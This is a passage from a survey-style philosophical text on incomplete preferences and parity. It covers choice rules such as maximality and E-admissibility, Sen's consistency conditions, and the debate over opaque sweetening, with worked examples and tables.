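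Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot identify incommensurable options. An agent that combines its objectives into one weighted score treats every pair as ranked or tied. An agent that lists the options that no alternative beats on every objective will list both A and B, whether the person it serves is indifferent between them or has a gap. Wang's argument is sound for such lists. A set of utility functions can distinguish a tie from a gap, because the functions all give tied options equal utility but rank the options differently when there is a gap. It still cannot show whether the gap is a case of parity.

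Broome thinks a series of choices favours the vagueness account. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain in order to stay. The next day he takes a more dangerous passage, the only one left, which is definitely worse than the one he turned down. If staying is on a par or incomparable with both passages, neither choice was wrong. If "better" is vague, then on every sharpening either the safe passage was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous one. So the student definitely made a wrong choice, though it may be indeterminate which. Broome does not infer that the student had to stay on the second day, since the mistake may have been mostly in the first choice.

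Chang's idea of commitment offers another way to avoid the bad result. The student can commit himself to his mother and so give himself a new reason to stay, which still applies the next day. Broome replies that people can drift into a choice without committing themselves to anything. Rabinowicz can say that no permissible ranking places staying above the safe passage and the dangerous passage above staying, so a student who acts on one set of preferences throughout will not make both choices. But the student might change his preferences overnight. If his own ranking has a gap between staying and each passage, he can also make both choices without acting against a preference.

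## Rules for choosing from a menu: optimality, maximality and E-admissibility

An agent with incomplete preferences still has to choose, and its preferences may allow more than one option. Under Bewley's inertia rule, the choice depends on what the agent already has. Other rules use only the agent's preferences and the menu of available options, and each returns the options the agent may choose.

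### Optimal and maximal options

In 1997 Amartya Sen contrasted two such rules. An option is optimal if the agent weakly prefers it to every other option on the menu, and maximal if the agent strictly prefers no other option to it. The agent has a preferential gap between A and B, so neither is optimal on the menu {A, B}, but both are maximal.

An agent that insisted on optimality could not choose from {A, B}. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, considers this too strict, since an agent that can't compare two options should normally be free to take either. Maximality allows the agent to take either. It also selects the same options as optimality whenever preferences are transitive and the menu has an optimal option, as Seamus Bradley proves in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*. On {A+, A, D}, for example, A+ is both the only optimal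 option and the only maximal one.

Every finite menu has a maximal option if strict preference has no cycles. To find one, we start with any option and keep moving to one the agent strictly prefers until there is none. Without cycles we never return to an option we have left, so on a finite menu the search must end, and the option where it ends is maximal. The condition is also necessary, because if the agent strictly prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, nothing on the menu {x, y, z} is maximal. Infinite menus can lack a maximal option even without cycles, as when someone who prefers more money may name any whole number of dollars.

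Stewart (2020), in *Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability*, notes that we can describe maximal choice as optimal choice if we replace every incomparability with indifference. The new relation is complete, but it is intransitive when mild sweetening, a slight improvement to one of two incomparable options, leaves them incomparable.

### E-admissibility

Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility ("E" for "expectation"), in 1974 and defended it again in a later paper (Levi 1999, in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*). An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility on the menu under at least one pair of a probability distribution and a utility function that the agent has not ruled out.

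In the running example, the utility functions that the agent has not ruled out are the weighted averages of the two scores, with weight w on pay and 1 − w on fulfilment, where 0 < w < 1. Then A is worth 1 + 3w, B is worth 4 − 3w and C is worth 2. At w = ½, A and B are both worth 2.5, and at any other weighting one of them is worth more. No Aumann utility therefore selects C from {A, B, C}, so C, though maximal, is not E-admissible.

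Maximality lets C match A on one weighting and B on another, but E-admissibility requires a single weighting on which C matches both.

Excluding the weights 0 and 1 matters here because an agent that could maximise pay alone might choose D over A. Seamus Bradley finds the same flaw in E-admissibility for sets of probabilities and repairs it by deleting any E-admissible option that is not also maximal. Using only Aumann utilities, as here, prevents the problem.

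### Tossing a coin

As with Klaus's restaurants, C is no longer maximal if the agent can toss a coin between A and B and abide by the result. Maximality and E-admissibility then permit the same options.

The statistician Peter Walley, who endorsed maximality, proved a general result of this kind in 1991. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues report in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that the rules agree if the menu contains all mixtures of its options and the set of probabilities is convex and closed. They add a version for open sets of probabilities, which requires the menu to consist of finitely many options and their mixtures. Aumann's corrected Theorem B already implies that the rules agree in the running example.

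The rules can still disagree if the set of probabilities includes only part of its boundary. Schervish and colleagues give an example with three states and three options: a sure 0.2, a bet that pays 1 in the first state and nothing otherwise, and a gamble that pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states. The gamble is never best, because the sure payment beats it when the first state's probability is at most 0.2, and the bet beats it when that probability is higher. But the set comes so close to a tie between the gamble and the payment that no single mixture of the payment and the bet beats the gamble throughout the set. A mixture with any weight on the bet is worth less than the gamble at some points where the first state's probability is below 0.2. With no weight on the bet, the mixture only ties with the gamble at some points where that probability is above 0.2. The gamble is therefore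 maximal even when the agent can randomise, but it is not E-admissible.

Walley thought it reasonable to assume that menus contain mixtures. Levi replies that such menus are the exception, and that if all menus were like this, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. Levi is right about how to describe menus, but his reply doesn't show that the difference often matters in practice, since people usually have a coin or something that works like one. The rules differ for an agent that has no such device or can't be trusted to abide by the result.

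### Consistency from one menu to another

Sen also gave names to three conditions that relate choices from different menus:

- α: if a rule permits an option on a menu, it also permits that option on every smaller menu containing it.
- β: if a rule permits two options on a menu, then on any larger menu it permits both or neither.
- γ: if a rule permits an option on each of two menus, it also permits that option when we combine the menus.

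Seamus Bradley illustrates α with a diner who picks chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, then switches to steak on hearing that the fish has run out. Maximality and E-admissibility both rule out such switches, because removing options from a menu can't create a preference against those that remain, and a remaining option that was best under some weighting is still best under it.

Both rules violate β. They permit A and B on the menu {A, B}, but if we add A+, they reject A and keep B. This is a menu version of mild sweetening, so any rule that satisfied β here would have to ignore either the agent's preference for A+ over A or its preferential gap between A+ and B. Richard Bradley thinks rules should violate β in cases like this. Seamus Bradley agrees, because β makes sense only if a single scale measures all the options, so that two permissible options must be equally good.

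E-admissibility violates γ. It permits choosing C from {A, C}, where C is best if w is below ⅓, and from {B, C}, where C is best if w is above ⅔, but not from {A, B, C}. Maximality satisfies γ because it compares options in pairs, and a third option can't change how two others compare.

Stewart's *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* gives an example in which E-admissibility violates γ. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are yellow or blue in unknown proportion. One bet pays $3 on red or blue, another pays $3 on red or yellow, and the third option is a sure $1.50. There must be at least 30 blue balls or at least 30 yellow ones, so one of the bets has an expected value of at least $2. The sure payment is therefore E-admissible against either bet alone, but not against both together. Many people who dislike unknown odds would still take it, and maximality permits that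 choice.

These conditions determine what kind of preference relation can generate a rule's choices. Stewart reports that if there are finitely many options and a rule permits at least one from every menu, the rule satisfies α and β exactly when it picks the top options in a complete and transitive ranking. Such a rule satisfies α and γ exactly when it picks the maximal options under some relation whose strict part has no cycles. So no single relation between pairs of options, complete or incomplete, can produce the E-admissible choices in these examples.

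E-admissibility still satisfies α and a condition named after Mark Aizerman, under which removing options that the rule did not permit never makes another option permissible. Together, the two conditions characterise rules that permit whatever is best on at least one of several complete rankings. They also let an agent split a long menu into batches, find the permissible options in each, and apply the rule again to those options combined. The result is the same as if the agent had considered the whole menu at once.

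### Strong maximality

Richard Bradley thinks that incomplete preferences need not be fully transitive, and that maximality then permits too much. His alternative, strong maximality, first removes every option that is not maximal. It then removes any option that the agent regards as exactly as good as a removed one, and continues until no more can be removed.

His example is a teacher who grades three students in mathematics and English, with a range of scores for each.

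| Student | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

If two students' ranges in a subject overlap, the teacher sees no clear difference between them in that subject. Ann ranks above Bob because she is clearly better at mathematics and not clearly worse at English. Bob and Carol rank equally because each is clearly better than the other at one subject. Ann and Carol are unranked relative to each other because neither is clearly better at either subject. If the teacher picks one of the three for a prize, both Ann and Carol are maximal. Strong maximality removes Bob because Ann ranks above him, and then removes Carol because she ties with Bob, which leaves only Ann.

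Strong maximality satisfies α but violates γ here, since Carol is permissible when the only alternative is Ann and when the only alternative is Bob, but not when both are available. It permits at least one option from every nonempty finite set if and only if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict preference.

In the running example, the rule gives the same answers as maximality, and Richard Bradley proves that it does so whenever preferences are transitive. If x is better than y, and y is exactly as good as z, then transitivity makes x better than z, so z is not maximal. The argument for a separate rule therefore depends on intransitive preferences like the teacher's. That example is open to doubt, because the teacher counts two students as equal when each is clearly better at one subject. The agent in the running example would treat this as a gap, and would then have no reason to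 remove Carol.

### Interval dominance, worst cases and regret

Three other rules compare an option's value under one probability with another option's value under a different probability. To apply them, we can again treat each option's two scores as its utilities in rain and in dry weather, with w as the chance of rain. Since w can be as close to 0 or 1 as we like, the values of A and B each range from 1 to 4, the value of A+ from 2 to 5, and the value of D from 0 to 4. The value of C is always 2.

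Interval dominance removes an option if its highest value is no higher than some other option's lowest value. It removes very few options and respects only two of the agent's six strict preferences, those for A+ and B+ over C. Like the twofold rule of Echenique and colleagues, it uses only the ranges, so it permits A even when A+ is on the menu. The philosopher Henry Kyburg discussed a positive version, which permits an option only if its lowest value is at least as high as every other option's highest value. That version permits nothing on {A, B, C} and many other menus.

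The worst-case rule is the maxmin rule that Gilboa and colleagues used to complete Bewley's preferences. It picks the option whose lowest value is highest. On {A, B, C} it picks C, the one option that E-admissibility excludes. It satisfies both α and β because it ranks every option by a single number, but it can permit an option when another on the menu is strictly preferred. On the menu {A+, C}, it permits C even though A+ is strictly preferred, because both have a lowest value of 2.

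The regret rule picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option on the menu is smallest. On {A, C}, A can fall short by 1 (if rain is almost impossible) and C by 2 (if rain is almost certain), so the rule picks A. By symmetry, it picks B from {B, C}. But on {A, B, C}, A and B can each fall short by 3 and C only by 2, so it picks C. The rule violates α, since it picks C from the full menu but not from {A, C} or {B, C}. It also violates γ, since it permits A on {A, C} and on {A, B} but not on the combined menu. Seamus Bradley observes the same reversal in a similar example.

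| Rule | {A, B} | {A, A+, B} | {A, C} | {A, B, C} | {A+, C} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality | none | none | none | none | A+ |
| Maximality, strong maximality | A, B | A+, B | A, C | A, B, C | A+ |
| E-admissibility | A, B | A+, B | A, C | A, B | A+ |
| Interval dominance | A, B | A, A+, B | A, C | A, B, C | A+ |
| Worst case | A, B | A+ | C | C | A+, C |
| Regret | A, B | A+ | A | C | A+ |

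Seamus Bradley also says that the regret rule never permits an option when the agent strictly prefers another, but ties can produce exceptions. Suppose the menu contains A, D and a third option scoring (7, −10). As rain becomes almost certain, A and D both fall short of the third option by 3, the largest shortfall possible for either, so the rule permits D alongside A.

These three rules make more sense for unsettled beliefs than for unsettled tastes. If the scores are utilities in two states, they share a unit, so we can compare a score of 2 if it rains with a score of 1 if it is dry. Pay and fulfilment have no common unit, and if we triple every pay score, the worst-case rule picks B from {A, B, C} instead of C. Maximality and E-admissibility give the same answers before and after the tripling.

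We can also use a worst-case rule to break ties. Levi allows, but does not require, an agent to choose the E-admissible option with the best worst case. An agent who does this picks C from {A, C}, since both are E-admissible, but may pick either A or B from {A, B, C}. Adding B has made A permissible, which violates α. Levi accepts this because the agent has no overall ranking for its choices to reveal. If the agent instead applies the worst-case rule to the maximal options, as Walley's approach allows, it picks C from both menus and avoids the violation.

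Walley was uneasy about this use of worst cases. An agent that picks C over A and later C over B gets (4,4) in total, whereas A and B together would have given it (5,5). Levi answered that an agent that expects to face both choices should treat them as a single choice.

### Small changes to the menu

Small inaccuracies in describing a menu should ideally make little difference to what an agent may choose. Claude Berge's maximum theorem guarantees one form of this for complete and continuous preferences. If a sequence of menus converges, and best options from those menus converge too, then the limit of those options is a best option on the limiting menu. Economists use the theorem to prove that markets and games have equilibria.

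Maximality does not guarantee this. Suppose the agent can have A, which scores (4,1), or a second job that scores (3.9,2) at first, then (3.99,2), then (3.999,2) and so on. A is maximal each time because it pays slightly more. But in the limit the second job scores (4,2), and the agent strictly prefers it to A. E-admissibility has the same problem. When the second job scores (3.99,2), A is best only if pay has at least 100/101 of the weight. As the difference in pay shrinks to zero, the required weight approaches 1, a weight the agent has ruled out.

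Gorno and Rivello (2020), in *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences*, give a similar example with a shopper and a falling price, and provide two conditions that restore the guarantee for maximal options. The simpler one, midpoint continuity, requires that if the agent strictly prefers y to x, then some point on the line between them (possibly y, but not x) remains strictly preferred to x after any small enough changes to that point and to x. Given this condition, the theorem holds for fixed preferences and convex menus, which contain all the points between any two of their members. The agent in the running example violates the condition because every point on the line from (4,2) to (4,1) pays exactly 4, so even the smallest cut to the preferred option's pay removes the strict preference.

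Preferences satisfy midpoint continuity if finitely many continuous utility functions represent them and each function assigns any blend of two different options a higher value than the worse of the two. Expected utility functions don't meet the condition on blends, because they assign a blend of two equally good lotteries the same value as each lottery.

The second condition allows preferences to change along with the menus and does not require the menus to be convex. It concerns maximal domains, which are fully ranked sets that would no longer be fully ranked if any other option on the menu were added. If maximal domains on the successive menus converge, their limit must be a maximal domain on the limiting menu. In the example with the two jobs, A is a maximal domain by itself as long as there is a gap between it and the second job. In the limit the agent can rank both, so A alone is no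 longer a maximal domain and the condition fails. Gorno and Rivello show that the condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

### Maximality or E-admissibility?

Levi's main objection to maximality is that it uses too little of the agent's information. Suppose someone can take either of two bets on an event of unknown probability or decline both. One bet wins $55 if the event happens and loses $45 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Whatever the probability, one of the bets has an expected value of at least $5, so declining is not E-admissible. If the bets instead win $45 and lose $55, declining is best when the probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, so it is E-admissible. Although declining is not best at any probability in the first case, maximality permits all three options in both cases, because no option has a higher expected value than another at every probability.

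The argument is strongest when exactly one of the probabilities is the agent's own and the agent is unsure which. In that case, declining the first pair of bets is certainly a mistake by the agent's own standards. The same reasoning applies to C if the gaps come from vagueness in "better", because A or B is better than C on every sharpening.

But Levi wants the rule to hold for indeterminate probabilities too, where the agent has several probabilities and no fact makes any one of them correct. He argues by analogy that nobody should accept an option that isn't best under any permissible evaluation, just as nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible. The analogy is less convincing, because someone can choose C as a compromise without judging it best.

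Seamus Bradley counts the violation of γ against E-admissibility. If C is acceptable when A is the only alternative, and when B is the only alternative, it seems odd for C to become unacceptable when both are available. A person who picked C could reasonably ask which option would have been better, and there is no single answer.

De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, identifies the assumptions that divide the two rules. The setting is choice between gambles whose payoffs are in units of utility. The shared assumptions include that adding the same gamble to every option makes no difference, and that an agent rejects an option only if it is convinced that something else on the menu is better by some positive amount. The agent need not know which option that is, or by how much it is better. De Bock then considers two further axioms:

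- Binarity: a rule permits an option on a menu exactly when it permits that option against each of the others alone.
- Mixingness: if adding mixtures of the other options to a menu would lead the agent to reject an option, the agent rejects it even without them.

Given the shared assumptions, binarity characterises maximality, and mixingness characterises E-admissibility. In each case, the choices determine the set of probabilities. The set need not be closed, so the result covers someone who is certain that a coin is biased but does not know which way.

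The two axioms conflict over C. Binarity requires the agent to permit C on {A, B, C}, because C is permitted against A alone and against B alone. Mixingness requires the agent to reject C, because a coin toss between A and B would be better, even if no coin is available. De Bock proves that a rule satisfying the shared assumptions and both axioms must maximise expected utility under a single probability distribution. Under those assumptions, an agent with gaps in its preferences must therefore give up one of the two axioms.

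Seamus Bradley finds mixingness odd, since an agent choosing from one menu has no obvious reason to care what it would reject on a larger one. De Bock's reading of rejection supplies a reason, because an agent can be convinced that at least one of A and B is better than C without being convinced that A is or that B is. This is a good reason if there is a fact about which option is better. But if the agent simply has no settled trade-off, C is not worse than anything on the menu, and binarity seems the more natural requirement.

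Both rules may still permit too much. Seamus Bradley gives the example of a coin whose bias is completely unknown, so that it might always land heads or always land tails. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a penny whatever happens. With a fair coin, the first bet wins half the time and the second wins its pound about once in a thousand times. But if the coin always lands tails, the second bet is a penny better, so it is both maximal and E-admissible. The worst-case rule requires choosing it. The regret rule rejects it, because the first bet's expected payoff is never more than a penny below the second's, while the second's can be almost 70 pence below the first's.

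An agent could avoid the second bet by ruling out the most extreme biases, but it may have no evidence for doing so. Seamus Bradley concludes that maximality is necessary but not sufficient for rational choice, and that every stricter rule in the comparison has some flaw. On this view, calling an option permissible means only that the agent's preferences don't rule it out.

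## Choosing between lotteries whose outcomes cannot be ranked

An agent that cannot rank A against B may still have to choose between gambles that lead to one or the other. Hare (2010) describes such a case in *Take the sugar*. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two opaque boxes gets A and which gets B. The agent doesn't see the result, but it sees a dollar go into the right-hand box. Two plausible ways of choosing disagree about whether the agent must take that box or may take the other one.

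Philosophers call this the problem of opaque sweetening. In the running example, an extra point on each score can replace the dollar. The left-hand box then corresponds to the plain gamble in the table, and the right-hand box to the sweetened one.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | A (4,1) | B (1,4) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| sweetened | B+ (2,5) | A+ (5,2) | (3.5, 3.5) |

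The sweetened gamble has higher expected pay and higher expected fulfilment, so the agent in the running example strictly prefers it. So does any agent that has a multi-utility representation and prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, because no utility function in the set assigns the plain gamble a higher expected utility.

We can reach this verdict without adding up scores by using Stochastic Dominance. This principle requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first is at least as likely to give something at least as preferred as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to do so. Both gambles give a one-half chance of something at least as preferred as A, and likewise for B. But only the sweetened gamble can give something at least as preferred as A+ or B+.

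The sweetened gamble loses this advantage if we compare the gambles one state at a time. If the coin landed heads, the plain gamble gives A and the sweetened one gives B+. If it landed tails, they give B and A+. The agent has a gap between the two outcomes in each case, so she does not prefer the sweetened gamble's outcome to the plain one's, however the coin landed.

### Prospectism and deference

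Hare extends standard decision theory in two ways, one for each answer to the problem. The first, prospectism, permits an option exactly when it has the highest expected utility under some coherent completion of the agent's preferences, meaning a complete ranking that keeps every preference the agent already has. Every coherent completion ranks A+ above A and B+ above B, so the sweetened gamble has higher expected utility than the plain one under all of them, and prospectism forbids the plain gamble.

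Prospectism resembles E-admissibility, but it is more permissive if it completes only the ranking of outcomes. On the menu {A, B, C}, it then permits C, because a completion may place C above both A and B.

The rival extension, deferentialism, lets the agent defer to what it would prefer if it knew all the facts. In Doody's rough version, we choose a utility function separately for each state, within certain limits, and then calculate expected utility. Suppose we use 3 × pay + fulfilment for heads and pay + 3 × fulfilment for tails. The plain gamble is then worth 13 in either state and the sweetened one 11. If we swap the two functions, the sweetened gamble is worth 17 in either state and the plain one 7. Deferentialism therefore permits both gambles.

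Hare leans towards prospectism, and Bales and colleagues set out two of the arguments for its verdict. One is that the dollar is a reason to take the right-hand box, and the agent knows of no reason to take the left-hand one. For instance, the chance of getting A is the same with either box.

The other argument compares the case with a simpler one, in which a coin toss determines whether a single box holds A or B, and the agent can take the box with or without a dollar. Refusing the dollar would be irrational. Taking the box with the dollar gives even chances of A+ and B+, and taking it without gives even chances of A and B. The two boxes in the original case give the same chances. If only the outcomes and their probabilities matter, the agent must take the dollar in both cases.

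### The case for permitting the plain gamble

Bales and colleagues think the two cases differ. Taking the dollar gives a preferred outcome in every state in the one-box case, but in no state in the two-box case. They defend a principle they call Competitiveness, under which an option is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than the outcome of any alternative. Both boxes meet this condition in the two-box case.

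They also point out that the intuition about one box does not depend on the odds. If someone rolls a die and puts A in the box only on a six, refusing the dollar is still irrational. With two boxes, the odds matter. Suppose the right-hand box, with its sweetening, holds A if the die lands on six and B otherwise. In the running example, the right-hand box then has expected scores of (2.5, 4.5) and the left-hand box (3.5, 1.5), so the agent has a gap between them and prospectism now permits either box.

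The agent in the running example prefers the right-hand box only if the chance that it holds A is between ⅓ and ⅔. If we allow every completion of the outcome ranking, the chance must be exactly ½, because a completion can make the difference between A and B as large as we like compared with the sweetening. Bales and colleagues find this mismatch surprising. But a prospectist can reply that the argument assumed only that options with the same chances of the same outcomes are equally permissible, and that the chances in the two cases differ once the die replaces the coin.

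They reply to the argument from reasons that a dollar is better only if other things are equal, and here they are not, because taking the dollar means giving up either A or B. To show how counting separate benefits can mislead, they describe someone who has lost everything in a fire and is choosing between two boxes from a charity. The boxes contain vouchers for a shop that sells suits (A) and a shop that sells casual clothes (B).

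| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| right | A, a suit and a dollar | B and a dollar |
| left | B and a suit | A |

This person very strongly prefers the casual voucher with a suit to anything that includes the suit voucher, and so should take the left-hand box. But the two boxes have the same chance of containing A, the same chance of containing B and the same chance of containing a suit, and only the right-hand box is sure to contain a dollar. If we count these benefits separately, the right-hand box is better.

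In this example, a suit is worth more to someone who doesn't have a voucher for suits, so we can't always break outcomes into parts and value each part separately. This is no objection to the verdict in the running example, where the value of pay doesn't depend on the level of fulfilment, or vice versa.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, bases her argument for the same permission on the purpose of decision theory. In her example, a donor is choosing between a meals programme for the homeless and an arts programme in a poor school, which she assumes to be on a par. One charity's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. By driving east, the donor could also give a lift to someone walking that way with a heavy suitcase. The lift is too small a benefit to end the parity between the charities, so the donor knows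 that neither direction will lead to a better outcome than the other.

Under Schoenfield's principle, LINK, you must choose an option if you are certain that it will bring about more value than the other. If you are certain that neither will bring about more value than the other, you are not required to choose one over the other. On this view, expected value matters only because it helps us bring about actual value. Schoenfield argues that a theory that required the donor to drive east would have "an expected-value fetish", and compares it to a doctor who insists on spinach when everyone knows that kale is no less healthy.

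LINK conflicts with every rule that requires an option whenever all the admissible functions give it higher expected value. If the options are gambles and the functions are those in a multi-utility representation, these rules include both maximality and E-admissibility. Treating the gap in the ranking as vagueness does not avoid the conflict, because the donor would still definitely have to drive east while being certain that neither outcome is definitely better.

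Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019) questions whether decision theory must satisfy LINK. Suppose a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000. Taking both is certain to give you $1,000 more than taking only the box. Evidential decision theory nevertheless recommends taking only the box, because doing so is evidence that it contains the million. The theory therefore violates LINK even when the agent's preferences are complete.

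The reply shows that LINK is controversial, but it doesn't help much with the opaque boxes, where the choice is no evidence of how the coin landed. If we restrict LINK to such cases, evidential decision theory satisfies it whenever preferences are complete. Doody's other reply is more relevant. Someone who took the sweetened box can explain the choice by pointing to the dollar, but anything that someone who took the plain box could mention applies equally to the other box.

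### The case against it

Ralf Bader defended Stochastic Dominance in a 2018 paper on opaque sweetening. According to Doody, Bader argues that how good things could have been matters, as well as how an option compares with what the agent would otherwise have received. The sweetened gamble guarantees something better than an outcome the plain gamble was just as likely to give.

Francis and Gustafsson take the same side and argue against a principle they call Statewise Maximality. It implies that if an agent need not prefer one gamble's outcome to another's in any state, it need not prefer the first gamble to the second. They think the best argument for the principle appeals to full information. The agent is certain that it would not prefer the sweetened gamble if it knew how the coin had landed, so it need not prefer that gamble now.

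They reply that we can't always defer to our better-informed selves in this way. Suppose one gamble on a fair coin gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives the reverse. You know that you will prefer one of the gambles once you learn how the coin landed, but you should be indifferent between them before the toss. A defender of deference therefore has to explain why you may adopt your informed self's lack of preference but not its lack of indifference.

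Deferring only on positive relations, and not on negative ones such as "not indifferent", doesn't seem to solve the problem, because "either preferred or dispreferred" seems to be a positive relation and fails in the same example. Deferring only on matters that settle what you should choose doesn't solve it either. Suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. Your informed self would certainly prefer one of the bets to not betting, but if the odds are bad enough, you should not bet. These examples undermine the argument from deference, but someone who finds Competitiveness plausible as an extension of dominance reasoning doesn't need that argument.

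A different defence of Statewise Maximality starts from the idea that gambles matter only because of the outcomes they lead to. If the agent will not prefer the outcome of the sweetened gamble, there seems to be no basis for preferring the gamble. Francis and Gustafsson accept the starting point but ask how to apply it. The defence seems to treat a state as neutral whenever the agent has a gap between the two outcomes in that state. In that case, a gamble that is preferred in one state and dispreferred in none should be preferred overall. They call this stronger principle Strict Statewise Maximality and show that it leads to a cycle. The three states are equally likely:

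| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

The agent prefers G₁'s outcome to G₂'s in state 1 and has a gap between their outcomes in the other two states, so the principle requires it to prefer G₁ to G₂. Likewise, it must prefer G₂ to G₃ because of state 2, and G₃ to G₁ because of state 3. Bader had tried a similar argument, but Francis and Gustafsson note that the published example does not produce a cycle. The agent in the running example avoids the cycle because all three gambles have the same expected scores, (10/3, 7/3), and it is indifferent between them.

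The cycle does not refute Competitiveness, which only permits options and never requires a preference. Doody rejects the strict principle but thinks an option that is sometimes better and never worse is at least permissible. The cycle is a bigger problem for Bales and colleagues, who also find a stronger principle plausible. It requires an agent to choose a competitive option whenever some options are competitive and others are not, which gives the same cyclic result when the agent chooses between two gambles. Francis and Gustafsson think Doody's reasons for permitting an option are equally reasons for preferring it, and so lead anyone who accepts them toward the cycle.

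They propose instead that a preference between gambles should rest on the considerations that favour their outcomes, such as pay and fulfilment. On heads, the plain gamble is ahead by 2 on pay and behind by 4 on fulfilment. On tails, it is behind by 4 on pay and ahead by 2 on fulfilment. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the plain gamble is behind on average on both pay and fulfilment. They call ignoring this because neither outcome is preferred overall "an overall-ranking fetish", and they make the same criticism of Negative Dominance.

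### An argument from transitivity and the sure-thing principle

Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for the sweetened gamble. They assume transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which lets an agent ignore any state where two gambles have the same outcome. An agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if it doesn't care whether it gets X on heads and Y on tails or the reverse.

They first show that coin-flip indifference is transitive. Suppose the agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z, and consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

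| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | X | Z | Y |
| H₂ | Y | Z | X |
| H₃ | Z | Y | X |
| H₄ | Z | X | Y |

H₁ and H₂ have the same outcome in state 2 and swap X and Y in the other two states, so the agent is indifferent between them. It is likewise indifferent between H₂ and H₃, which swap Y and Z, and between H₃ and H₄, which swap X and Y. By transitivity, it is indifferent between H₁ and H₄, which have the same outcome in state 3 and swap X and Z in the other two. The agent is therefore coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.

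Some outcomes are worse than both A and B in every respect, such as a hated, unpaid job scoring (0,0). If a coin toss decides whether the agent gets A or this job, it seems irrational to care which side of the coin gives A. The same is true of B. So the agent is coin-flip indifferent between A and the bad job, and between the bad job and B. By transitivity, it is also coin-flip indifferent between A and B. It is therefore indifferent between the plain gamble and the reversed one, which gives B on heads and A on tails. The sweetened gamble is better than the reversed one in both states, so the agent must prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one.

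Opaque sweetening gives no reason to doubt the premise about the bad job, which concerns only outcomes that the agent can compare on every dimension. So the argument need not be circular, even though this premise also judges gambles by their chances alone. To keep Statewise Maximality along with transitivity and the sure-thing principle, an opponent would have to care whether a one-half chance of escaping the bad job depends on heads or on tails. That is hard to accept, and giving up transitivity seems easier. Francis and Gustafsson admit that transitivity may be less compelling if gaps are rational, but they still find it more compelling than Statewise Maximality.

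### Two impossibility results

Doody presents the original puzzle as a conflict between four principles, which an agent with gaps cannot satisfy together:

- Neutrality: the agent is indifferent between options that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
- Strict Dominance: the agent prefers an option whose outcome it prefers in every state.
- Sensitivity to Sweetening: if the agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, it prefers X to Z.
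- Never Worse: if one option's outcome is not dispreferred to another's in any state, the agent need not prefer the other option.

The argument again uses the reversed gamble. Neutrality implies that the agent is indifferent between the reversed gamble and the plain one, and Strict Dominance implies that the agent prefers the sweetened gamble to the reversed one. Given these two results, Sensitivity to Sweetening implies that the agent prefers the sweetened gamble to the plain one. But Never Worse implies that the agent may lack this preference.

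In practice, the choice is between Neutrality and Never Worse. Theories that treat options as lotteries are already committed to Neutrality, because a lottery is only a list of outcomes and their probabilities. The plain and reversed gambles are the same lottery, so these theories cannot express the claim that it matters which outcome occurs in which state. Rabinowicz also defends a principle much like Neutrality, while Schoenfield and Bales et al. reject such principles.

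Doody thinks Neutrality and Never Worse are both too contentious for the result to show much, and gives another result that replaces them with two weaker principles. The first, Never Worse, Likely Better, applies only if one option is never worse than the other and has more than an even chance of being better. The second, Orthogonal Equipoise, applies only if there is no gap between the two options' outcomes in any state. It then requires indifference if each option has the same expected advantage over the other. Doody combines these principles with dominance and transitivity.

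The example replaces A and B with a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, which the agent can't rank even if one comes with $20. A coin and a die determine the outcomes. The agent values money linearly and independently of the holidays.

| Option | Heads, die lands 1 | Heads, 2–6 | Tails, die lands 1 | Tails, 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | skiing, $17.50 | skiing, $17.50 | beach, $17.50 | beach, $17.50 |
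| Cash | beach, $17 | beach, $17 | skiing, $17 | skiing, $17 |
| Draw | beach | beach, $20.25 | skiing | skiing, $20.25 |
| Roll | beach | skiing, $20 | skiing | beach, $20 |

The agent must prefer each option to the one below it. The choice between Pay and Cash is a case of opaque sweetening with a bonus of 50 cents, and Doody derives the preference for Pay from Orthogonal Equipoise, using gambles between a holiday and nothing. Cash is better than Draw because a sure $17 is worth more than a five-sixths chance of $20.25, which has an expected value of about $16.88. Draw is better than Roll because, when the die lands on anything but 1, Roll only swaps the two holidays and pays 25 cents less. By transitivity, the agent must prefer Pay to Roll.

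But unless the die lands on 1, Roll gives the same holiday as Pay and leaves the agent with $2.50 more. If it lands on 1, the agent cannot rank the two outcomes. Roll is never worse and has a five-sixths chance of being better, so it is hard to see why the agent should have to prefer Pay.

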